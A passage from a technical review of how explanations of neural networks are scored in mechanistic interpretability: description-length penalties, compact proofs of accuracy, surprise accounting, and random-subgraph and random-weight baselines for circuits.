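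They use a deliberately bad decomposition to show that a short description for each input isn't enough. For every training text, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that text and mark all the other components as unimportant for it. A final component could make the sum of all the components match the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

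To rule this out, their method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, wholly or in part. Leaving some of the lookup table's unused components switched on would ruin its output. The method can't test every combination, so during training it tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

This requirement seems to prevent feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use, by a stricter definition than before, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes, the number of features instead grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

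The reconstruction was less impressive. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping all the pieces gave 2.72, and keeping only those that mattered for each token gave about 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, under three ways of counting active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

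The requirement about removing pieces also holds only partly. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after a 20-step search for damaging removals and 25 nats after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, because a search can add up tiny effects from many pieces that are practically irrelevant. They don't yet know how much resistance is enough.

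The length of the message depends heavily on what the receiver knows. Someone who already has all 10,000 pieces needs about 13 bits to identify each one, or roughly 2,700 bits for the 205 that matter at a token. Someone who wants to understand only that token must receive the 205 pieces themselves. Each contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so at 8 bits per number the message is 2.5 to 6.3 million bits long. Bushnaq and colleagues account for both receivers when they group pieces into larger components. Their penalty adds the bits needed to name a component to a multiple of its rank, because they want each description to be short and descriptions of different inputs to share parts.

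Neither figure includes the separate network that predicts which pieces matter. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A reader needs this network only to produce a list of the important pieces for a new text.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a short description of the weights a network uses on an input is only a proxy for a short description of its computation, which also includes the nonlinear steps between the weights. They found signs that a single rank-1 piece can serve two unrelated computations, one when its input is positive and the other when it is negative. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to separate such cases, but they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

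Measuring the explanation in bits still required choosing the strength of the sparsity penalty, which remained one of the most sensitive settings. The decomposition collapsed and reconstructed the model poorly when the penalty was too high, and too many pieces were active at once when it was too low.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

A decomposition can be short and still contain parts that nobody understands. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include this problem in the score. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box is a part that computes something. The compositional description length of an explanation is

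L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms count the bits needed to describe the structure, which depend only on the network and how the researcher divides it. Smaller parts have shorter descriptions but need more wiring, so the best division balances the two. The last term counts the bits needed to describe how to translate what the parts compute into human concepts, including the translation maps that a count of edges leaves out. An eight-layer map, like those used to find an algorithm in untrained networks, would make this term much larger.

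Gauderis and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to describe the structure of a small linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies two animals and two colors. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Division of the classifier | Bits |
|---|---|
| One box for everything | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animals and colors, both using a shared intermediate step | 1,824 |
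| The same, without the connection from the shared step to the color output | 1,744 |

The last division is shorter, and it is easier to understand because it separates the two tasks. It could be even shorter. Because the classifier is linear, the intermediate step and the animal output could merge into one box with 64 parameters instead of 136, saving at least another 576 bits.

Their main theorem is that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the compositional description length. They first show that describing the result of a translation takes no more bits than describing the translation rule and the thing it translates. They then show that describing what the whole network computes takes no more bits than describing its parts and their wiring. Researchers can therefore minimize a quantity that they can partly compute, instead of an ideal length that they can't.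 But this quantity is only an upper bound, so a decomposition with a smaller bound doesn't necessarily have a shorter best explanation.

### Limiting the error instead of adding it

The usual MDL approach would add the length of the corrections to this total. Gauderis and colleagues instead look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a limit chosen by the user. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression, similarly looks for the smallest file of acceptable quality. They chose this approach because they argue that adding the two lengths suits noisy data, whereas a researcher has exact access to the network.

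Suppose the receiver in the invented example lacks the weights. Naming the edges and sending their content then takes 299 bits for A, 1,489 for B and 8,192 for W. If the limit on misfit is 0.65 nats per prompt, A is the shortest explanation that qualifies. At 0.5 nats it is B, and at 0.04 only W qualifies. These results don't change when the researcher adds more prompts of the same kind, so a per-prompt limit prevents W from being chosen just because the sample is large.

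A limit can also select the candidate with 60 edges and a misfit of 0.55 nats per prompt, which no fixed penalty per edge selects. With a limit of 0.6 nats, A no longer qualifies, and the 60-edge candidate takes 805 bits, far fewer than B. The user still has to decide how much error is acceptable, but this is often easier than deciding how many nats an edge is worth. The limit doesn't help when the receiver has the weights, since W still takes 0 bits and satisfies any limit.

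Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to each part as well as to the final output. The interpretation of a part must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct approximately what that part does. "A mathematical function" is a true and very short description of any part, but no one could reconstruct the part from it. Exact reconstructions of every part would together reproduce the whole network, but small errors in approximate ones could build up from part to part, so the output needs its own check.

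### Whose code?

The length of a message depends on the language it is written in. A few words can describe a chess position to an experienced player, but a beginner would need a paragraph. Shorter names correspond to higher probabilities, so choosing a code amounts to choosing prior probabilities. Someone could therefore object that description length only appears objective, and that a different interpreter would rank the same explanations differently.

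Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and abilities, but they confine this dependence to the interpretation term. By their parsimony criterion, a new decomposition is better only if it saves at least as many structural bits as it adds to the interpretation term. A decomposition with fewer, nonlinear parts could fail this test if it replaces parts that match human concepts in a simple linear way.

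Since the effort of interpretation is hard to measure, they also suggest choosing a structural code that gives shorter descriptions to parts people are likely to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code always ranks decompositions in the same order as the effort needed to interpret them, then any structural compression also meets the parsimony criterion. They motivate this with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of a capable system. The theorem doesn't need the conjecture, and they add that if the conjecture is wrong, the code will only be less efficient.

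This makes the assumption explicit but doesn't show that any particular code satisfies it. The guarantee requires a code that already ranks decompositions by how easy they are to interpret, but researchers wanted to find out whether sparsity or low rank does this. Absorption is a reason to doubt that sparsity does, since a sparser set of features can be harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues note that the code in their own worked example lacks the required property. One could test a code by asking people to predict a network's behavior from different decompositions and checking whether shorter descriptions lead to better predictions.

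Description length also leaves out the work of using an explanation. Gauderis and colleagues point out that standard measures of complexity assume a receiver with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. A few lines of code can take years to run, and a short list of edges may require a long argument to work out what the circuit will do. The length of a proof includes the steps of that argument.

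## Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They score the explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and by how much computation it takes to check the proof.

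### From an explanation to a guarantee

The proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, b. The other is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Checking the proof for a particular network mostly means running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They don't count the work of finding the proof.

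The explanation determines which computations the program can skip and how the program bounds the resulting error. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or compute-intensive, but not false. For the unexplained parts of the network, the proof has to use the activations that would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the full amount of computation. Claiming an accuracy of at least 0% takes none. Between these extremes, running the network on half of the inputs can certify an accuracy of up to 50%. In episode 40 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), Jason Gross described this as the baseline for a proof that involves no understanding, and an explanation has to do better.

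In the invented example, suppose the network answers all 1,000 prompts correctly and each proof certifies exactly the behaviors its candidate covers. Suppose also that a proof takes one step to use an edge on one prompt, and one step to bound the effect of an edge left out of the circuit across all prompts.

| Candidate | Steps | Share of full cost | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 × 1,000 + 1,004 = 21,004 | 2.1% | 40% |
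| B | 120 × 1,000 + 904 = 120,904 | 11.8% | 60% |
| W | 1,024 × 1,000 = 1,024,000 | 100% | 100% |

W is a valid explanation here, but it is no better than the baseline. A and B are both well above the baseline. W, A and B are all on the Pareto frontier, so the method doesn't rank A against B. Adding prompts favored W under AIC and description length, but it doesn't here, because W's proof gets longer with every prompt. The table's results for A and B are optimistic, since both would certify 0% if the worst-case effect of the missing edges were large enough to change the answers.

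### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, and the network has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all.

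The networks use a simple method in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The attention scores come from a matrix that is almost rank 1, and its main direction corresponds to the size of the number.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average of what the head copies. For the input (40, 62, 3, 0), the largest number is 62 and the last is 0. The head could attend to a mixture of 40 and 3, but the worst case for any wrong answer has a single number in place of both. If the network is right on sequences such as (40, 62, 40, 0) and (3, 62, 3, 0), it must therefore be right on the original. The program only has to check combinations of a largest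 number, a last number and one other, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

Sub-cubic proofs can't check all these triples. They rely on attention rising steadily with a number's size, so they can group all numbers far enough below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

Such shortcuts lose accuracy when they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and another is within 1 of 0 when y = 1 and within 1 of 10 when y = 2. Their sum is always at least 9. Adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because the two minimums use different values of y. The researchers' "mean+diff trick" moves the average of the second quantity at each y into the first before taking the minimums. The minimums are then 10 and −1, which give the correct bound of 9.

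| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with a rank-1 approximation of attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The cubic proof certifies most of the accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than running every input. Checking inputs one at a time with as many operations as the proof uses would cover only about four of the 16.8 million.

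The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values one would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior if the structure assumed by the proof were correct. Without any explanation, that means 64 output scores for each input, or 2³⁰ values in total. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. This correlation is probably partly built in, since the same list of cases determines both numbers.

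A comparison across networks is better evidence that the method rewards good explanations. Several proofs treat the attention matrix as exactly rank 1. The guarantee was tighter in those of the 151 networks where this was closer to the truth, without the proof being longer. The clearest of these trends explained 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. After they removed the main direction from the attention matrix, the small remainder looked almost random. Setting such a remainder to zero would probably do no harm, so it wouldn't matter in an ordinary ablation test, but a proof has to show that it can't add up to something harmful.

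The attention matrix is the product of four others, and multiplying them out would show directly how small the remainder is. To save time, a shorter proof bounds the remainder in each factor separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst possible way. The slides for an earlier talk by Gross, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, give figures for this. The largest difference the remainder made within any row was about 1.85. The best bound that was fast to compute was 5.67, bounding the four factors separately gave 43, and an even faster method gave 2,732. Bounds this loose can reduce the certified accuracy to zero.

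Multiplying matrices is feasible even in large networks, as Gross told Filan, but the nonlinear steps between them make the problem much harder because the proof has to consider the different ways those steps could interact. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers.

This makes a poor score hard to interpret. Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that would stop them. Most people who ask for an explanation want only the description, but a proof can be long or weak because it also has to rule out interference.

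### Checking an MLP without listing its inputs

The four-number networks had no MLP, the component whose nonlinear functions are hardest to compress. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked this by running it on every pair of numbers.

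The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, for a few different frequencies k. For inputs a and b, the MLP receives the angle k(a + b)/2 and has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The nonlinear function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each of the 512 neurons computes the area of one rectangle under the curve. Its weights set the rectangle's width and the value of φ at which the neuron measures the height.

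With the explanation, checking takes less computation because the curve can't be very steep. In the nonlinear part of the calculation, its slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. The error of each rectangle is therefore limited by how far the rectangle extends from the point where the neuron samples the curve's height. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and covers every input, whereas running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs would take about 1.8 million neuron evaluations.

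In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. They treat any bound below 1 as informative, which is a weak standard. Among other networks that fit the explanation well, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. The bounds are still loose because the explanation doesn't account for how rectangles that are too high in one place partly cancel those that are too low in another, which the researchers couldn't prove without much more computation.

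### Comparing rival explanations

Proofs can also distinguish between explanations that other tests can't tell apart. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Other researchers had already published two explanations of how such networks work.

Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both explanations had missed. In an idealized network with this symmetry, one run is enough to check every input, so most of the proof bounds the difference between the idealized network and the real one. Their proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof they built from one of the earlier explanations guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the networks.

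The new proof also certified nothing for about half of the networks. These failures led the researchers to gaps in their explanation. When they inspected the networks, they found that many departed from it, for example by leaving out some of the terms it requires.

Wu and colleagues still don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation. The earlier explanation described real features of the networks, and translating it into a proof more carefully might have given a better bound. A tight bound, however, is strong evidence for an explanation. Causal interventions were weaker evidence here. When Wu and colleagues repeated earlier interventions on a network that couldn't fit the earlier explanation, the results still changed in the direction that explanation predicted.

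### How far the method has scaled

In all these studies, people had to write the proofs for each task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof first assumes that the crosscoder is perfect and calculates how well the network would then perform. It then bounds the error layer by layer:

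error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in every layer, ten layers could multiply an early error by 1,024.

The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The guarantee was useless for the full model, though not within a single MLP layer. Much of the new error in a layer comes from features that affect the same neuron, so the paper adds a training penalty for this overlap. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty therefore made the features easier to reason about separately, but it did not produce a useful guarantee for the full model.

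Other recent work certifies narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as which words receive the most, that hold for a bounded set of changes to one input. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to individual transformer blocks for a given set of prompts. Neither shows that an explanation accounts for a model's overall accuracy.

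Gross suggests judging progress by how the number of steps in a proof grows with the number of parameters and inputs. Running a network on every input takes roughly parameters × inputs steps, while an ideal explanation would need only about parameters + inputs, enough to look at each parameter and each input once. In the invented example, that would be 2,024 steps, about a tenth of what A requires.

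### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first compact-proofs study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it because the digits show no pattern. ARC therefore studies heuristic explanations. These assume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and they can change when someone finds more. ARC's heuristic explanation of the four-number network estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs' lower bounds did.

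To score such explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to how loose its bound is. Both are in bits, so they can be added, as in a two-part code.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, each of these outputs carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads.

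| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25, bits to explain. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to state and saves barely more than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one half always outputs TRUE and so does the final OR.

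A lookup table can be an acceptable explanation under this score if no other explanation has a lower total. That seems right for a network that has memorized unrelated facts.

ARC's researchers say that surprise accounting and minimum description length share a basic idea but solve different problems. Minimum description length is a way to select a model for a set of data. Given the 256 inputs and outputs, it would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the original circuit stays fixed, and the task is to explain why it always outputs TRUE.

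The number of bits still depends on an assumption about what the circuit might have been. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit because ARC considered only AND and OR, and treated them as equally likely. With XOR as a third equally likely option, it would count as about 1.6 bits. ARC calls this choosing a reference class and acknowledges that it has no general way to do so. Surprise accounting therefore depends on a prior, as description length does.

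### The length of the weights or the length of the computation

Proof length and description length can give different results because a description compresses the network's weights, while a proof compresses its trace, the record of every calculation the network performs on every input. The description's length stays the same however often someone runs the network.

Filan asked why researchers couldn't keep their usual tests and add a penalty for the size of a compressed file describing each part. Gross replied that if a network always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a complete and very short description. That description covers what the network does but not how, whereas a proof has to connect the claim to the particular weights.

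Filan objected that the proofs seemed to compress the network anyway, for instance by replacing a large matrix with a rank-1 approximation. Gross answered that the description of the weights can get longer while the trace gets shorter. For example, a wide, sparse replacement for a network may have more parameters than the original but use only a few of them on each input.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Bushnaq argues that every operation a network can perform takes up some bits in its weights. The total description length of the weights should then grow in proportion to the number of distinct operations, and would be a natural count of mechanisms regardless of how often each one runs. Bushnaq derives the idea from a theoretical construction whose proof was unfinished at the time, not from measurements of trained networks.

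In another post, Bushnaq calls the whole trade-off between length and accuracy premature. He compares researchers who don't understand how GPT-4 can talk at all to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who needs to learn how a combustion engine works rather than get a shorter blueprint of every part. A compact-proofs researcher replied in the same thread that the blueprint's length is the wrong length to consider, and that understanding comes from compressing the trace over all the training data. On this view, a scholar who already knew how sparks form and how gasoline burns could in principle follow a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion, but would need compression to help hold it all in mind.

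The trace is the better choice for ruling out the whole network as an explanation. W takes 0 bits to describe to someone who has the weights, but that person still has to run all 1,024 edges on every prompt. A lookup table doesn't avoid this work either, since someone would have to run the network to check each entry.

But a person can't necessarily follow a shorter trace. Even the sub-cubic proof for the four-number network takes about two million operations. That is far fewer than 140 trillion, but the proof doesn't show Bushnaq's scholar which few of the two million matter.

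## Testing against other subgraphs of the same size

Any 20 edges get the same Akaike-style penalty as candidate A's 20 and take the same number of bits to name, so a size penalty can't show whether A works because of its particular edges or because almost any 20 would do as well. In the invented example, A's misfit is 620 nats, compared with 1,000 for the empty circuit. If random sets of 20 edges also averaged about 620, the search that found A would have achieved nothing, yet A's AIC and description length would be the same. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to score other subgraphs with 20 edges.

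### Running the comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the unit of size, the type of ablation, the measure of faithfulness, and a set of prompts that played no part in the search.
2. Draw many random subgraphs with as many units as the candidate.
3. Score them in the same way as the candidate.
4. Count how many do at least as well as the candidate. If r out of B random subgraphs do, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1).

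The p-value is the probability that the candidate would rank this high if it were also drawn at random. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the candidate among the draws, so the p-value can't be zero. With 100 draws, the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

Suppose 100 random sets of 20 edges have misfits between 960 and 1,010 nats, and 100 random sets of 120 edges have misfits between 850 and 990. A (620) and B (430) each have a lower misfit than every random set of the same size. The test doesn't rank A against B, since it compares each only with subgraphs of its own size. But it does reject W, because only one subgraph has 1,024 edges, so W ties with every draw and gets a p-value of 1, the worst possible.

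Even if a candidate beats every random subgraph it is compared with, many better subgraphs of the same size may exist. If 3% of all subgraphs of that size were better, the candidate would still beat all 100 random draws about 5% of the time. A network with 1,024 edges has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 edges, so 3% of them would be more than 3 × 10³⁹ better circuits.

### Choosing the random subgraphs

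The simplest way to draw a random subgraph is to give every edge the same chance of selection, but this can make the comparison too easy. Twenty edges drawn this way from 1,024 will rarely form an unbroken path from the input to the output, so most such sets do almost nothing. A candidate circuit could beat them just by being connected. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues instead build each random circuit by adding paths from random walks between the network's input and output until it has enough edges.

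If edges near the output tend to affect predictions more than earlier ones, a circuit made mostly of late edges could outperform a uniformly random subgraph for that reason alone. A researcher can remove this advantage by drawing random subgraphs with the same number of edges in each layer as the candidate, and can match the mix of attention heads and MLP layers in the same way. Each added restriction makes the test harder to pass but leaves fewer subgraphs to draw from, and matching every property would leave only the candidate.

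### Six published circuits

Shi and colleagues also designed three strict tests, based on what an ideal circuit should do:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tests allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. Any remaining link means that the circuit left out something relevant.
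- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless edge. To get useless edges for comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. An edge fails if there is strong evidence that its effect doesn't exceed 90% of these.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights other researchers had generated from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as by completing the second "Dursley" after "Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. The last two are both in GPT-2 small. One performs the Mary-and-John task, and the other continues a date with a later year.

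| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes each test unless the evidence against it is strong enough, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The later-year and Mary-and-John circuits both failed the minimality test. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. All 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit had met the looser criterion of Wang and colleagues.

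The circuits looked better when compared with random circuits. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. A random circuit with 90% of the edges can do worse than a much smaller circuit because it still leaves out about a tenth of the edges that matter. In the invented example, a uniform draw of 90% of the edges would include all 20 of A's edges only about 12% of the time. If a circuit contained everything the model needs for a task, a random circuit should match it only when it includes the whole circuit. Shi and colleagues estimated how often this happened, and the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

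They also compared the damage from ablating each circuit with that from ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models did more damage than random circuits made from the remaining edges. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, the docstring circuit no longer stood out. For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt, but not when they were zeros. The damage from ablating a circuit is therefore not enough to judge it by, at least when the replacements come from a contrasting prompt.

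### Why a pass is weak evidence

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for a copying task with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Average circuit size ranged from 30.9% of the edges in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, to 2.8% in the largest, Pythia-1.4b. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. These sets were drawn uniformly and didn't have to be connected, so this was the easier form of the test.

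*MechRL* reports a similar check on the circuits that its agent found in GPT-2 small for seven behaviors it was not trained on. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 for all seven. Ablating the agent's circuits left the rest of the model with a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04.

These circuits may still have been larger than necessary. For choosing a pronoun that matches a name, the agent's circuit had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997, while ACDC reached 0.94 with 67 edges. The larger circuit could contain hundreds of edges that contribute almost nothing and still beat random circuits of the same size, as long as it included the few that matter. Candidate A would also pass with 100 useless edges added. The test therefore doesn't replace a minimality test or a penalty on size.

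The third check in *MechRL* is whether a circuit contains the components that people had already found by hand. The agent's circuits included 7 of 7 for the pronoun task, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement, and 7 of 8 for completing acronyms. This evidence has the advantage of coming from outside the search, but it also needs a size-matched baseline. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 of the roughly 32,000 edges, so if one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, 628 random edges would also recover nearly every head.

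A circuit of the same size from another search method is a harder baseline to beat than a random one. At the sizes ACDC chose for the copying task, its circuits recovered 79–99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while circuits from the gradient-based method EAP-IG recovered only 2–15%. In MechRL, the agent's circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges from EAP-IG on nine of ten behaviors. These comparisons show that the search added something beyond a simpler ranking of the edges.

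### Networks with random weights

Another baseline applies the same method to a different network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The equivalent in interpretability is a method that finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

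To check for this, a researcher keeps the network's architecture, replaces its weights with random ones, and repeats the whole analysis, including any search. After doing this for B random networks, the researcher computes the same p-value as before, with r now the number of random networks on which the method scored at least as well as on the real one. With random subgraphs, the researcher tests whether the chosen components are special within one network, but with random networks, the test is whether the method would have succeeded even without trained weights. The eight-layer translation maps of Sutter and colleagues, for example, succeeded on untrained language models.

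*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

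The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the input words and survives a pass through random layers. Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline, since a probe can beat it using information that was already in the input. In a third experiment, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something.

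Researchers can also randomize only one block to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained copy to test whether the result depends on late training. For circuits, the faithfulness measure f is unstable on a random network because the network can't do the task even before ablation, which leaves the denominator of f close to zero. Misfit doesn't have this problem because it doesn't divide by that quantity.

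### Two pathways that each suffice

A circuit can pass both kinds of baseline and still be one of several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B (unrelated to candidates A and B), each copy it. The output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

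Ablation sets a node to 0. Ablating node B makes the output A OR 0, which still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful, and only the empty circuit makes errors. Minimality wrongly rules out {A, B} because it contains a node it could do without, even though the network uses both nodes. Minimality also doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that treats them alike must give both circuits the same score.

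Comparing against circuits of the same size doesn't help either. The only one-node circuits are {A} and {B}, and they score the same, so {A} gets a p-value of 1. A useless circuit would also get a p-value of 1 if all the other circuits of its size were equally useless. A circuit that scores no better than others of its size may therefore still be a good one in a network with many good ones.

Interventions on single nodes do settle the question. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets node B to 1. The network outputs 1. The circuit {A} doesn't include node B, so it predicts 0. If X is 0 half of the time, the circuits make the following errors:

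| Circuit | No intervention | Node A set to 1 | Node B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only {A, B} predicts the network's output in every case. The value a node is set to matters. Setting node A to 0 in the full network changes nothing because node B still supplies the answer, so someone who ablated only one node at a time this way would conclude that neither matters.

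The correct circuit here contains all of the network's internal nodes. Making a test stricter, including by adding interventions, tends to favor the whole network. Using only values that a component takes on real inputs, such as 1 for node B, limits this tendency. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the redundant pathways, because a pathway may act as a backup only on some inputs.

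### Many circuits for one task

Pruning methods have the same ambiguity. ACDC would delete whichever of the two nodes it tested first, because the other could take over, and would then have to keep the remaining one. Bayat Makou and colleagues think something similar explains why their 75 circuits differed so much. In a large model with several workable routes, small differences between prompts can determine which route ACDC keeps.

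They ran ACDC three times for each group of words, with new words from the same group each time. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet in all five models, a circuit was about as accurate on the prompts from another run as on its own, with average ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared unstable edges, which ACDC had found for only one group of words, with the same number of random edges. They added each set to the edges that ACDC had found for every group. In Pythia-1.4b, the unstable edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words from their own group and by 73 points on the others. The random edges raised it by 1 point. The edges shared by most groups were nearly sufficient without the unstable edges, which were therefore probably substitutes for some of the shared ones.

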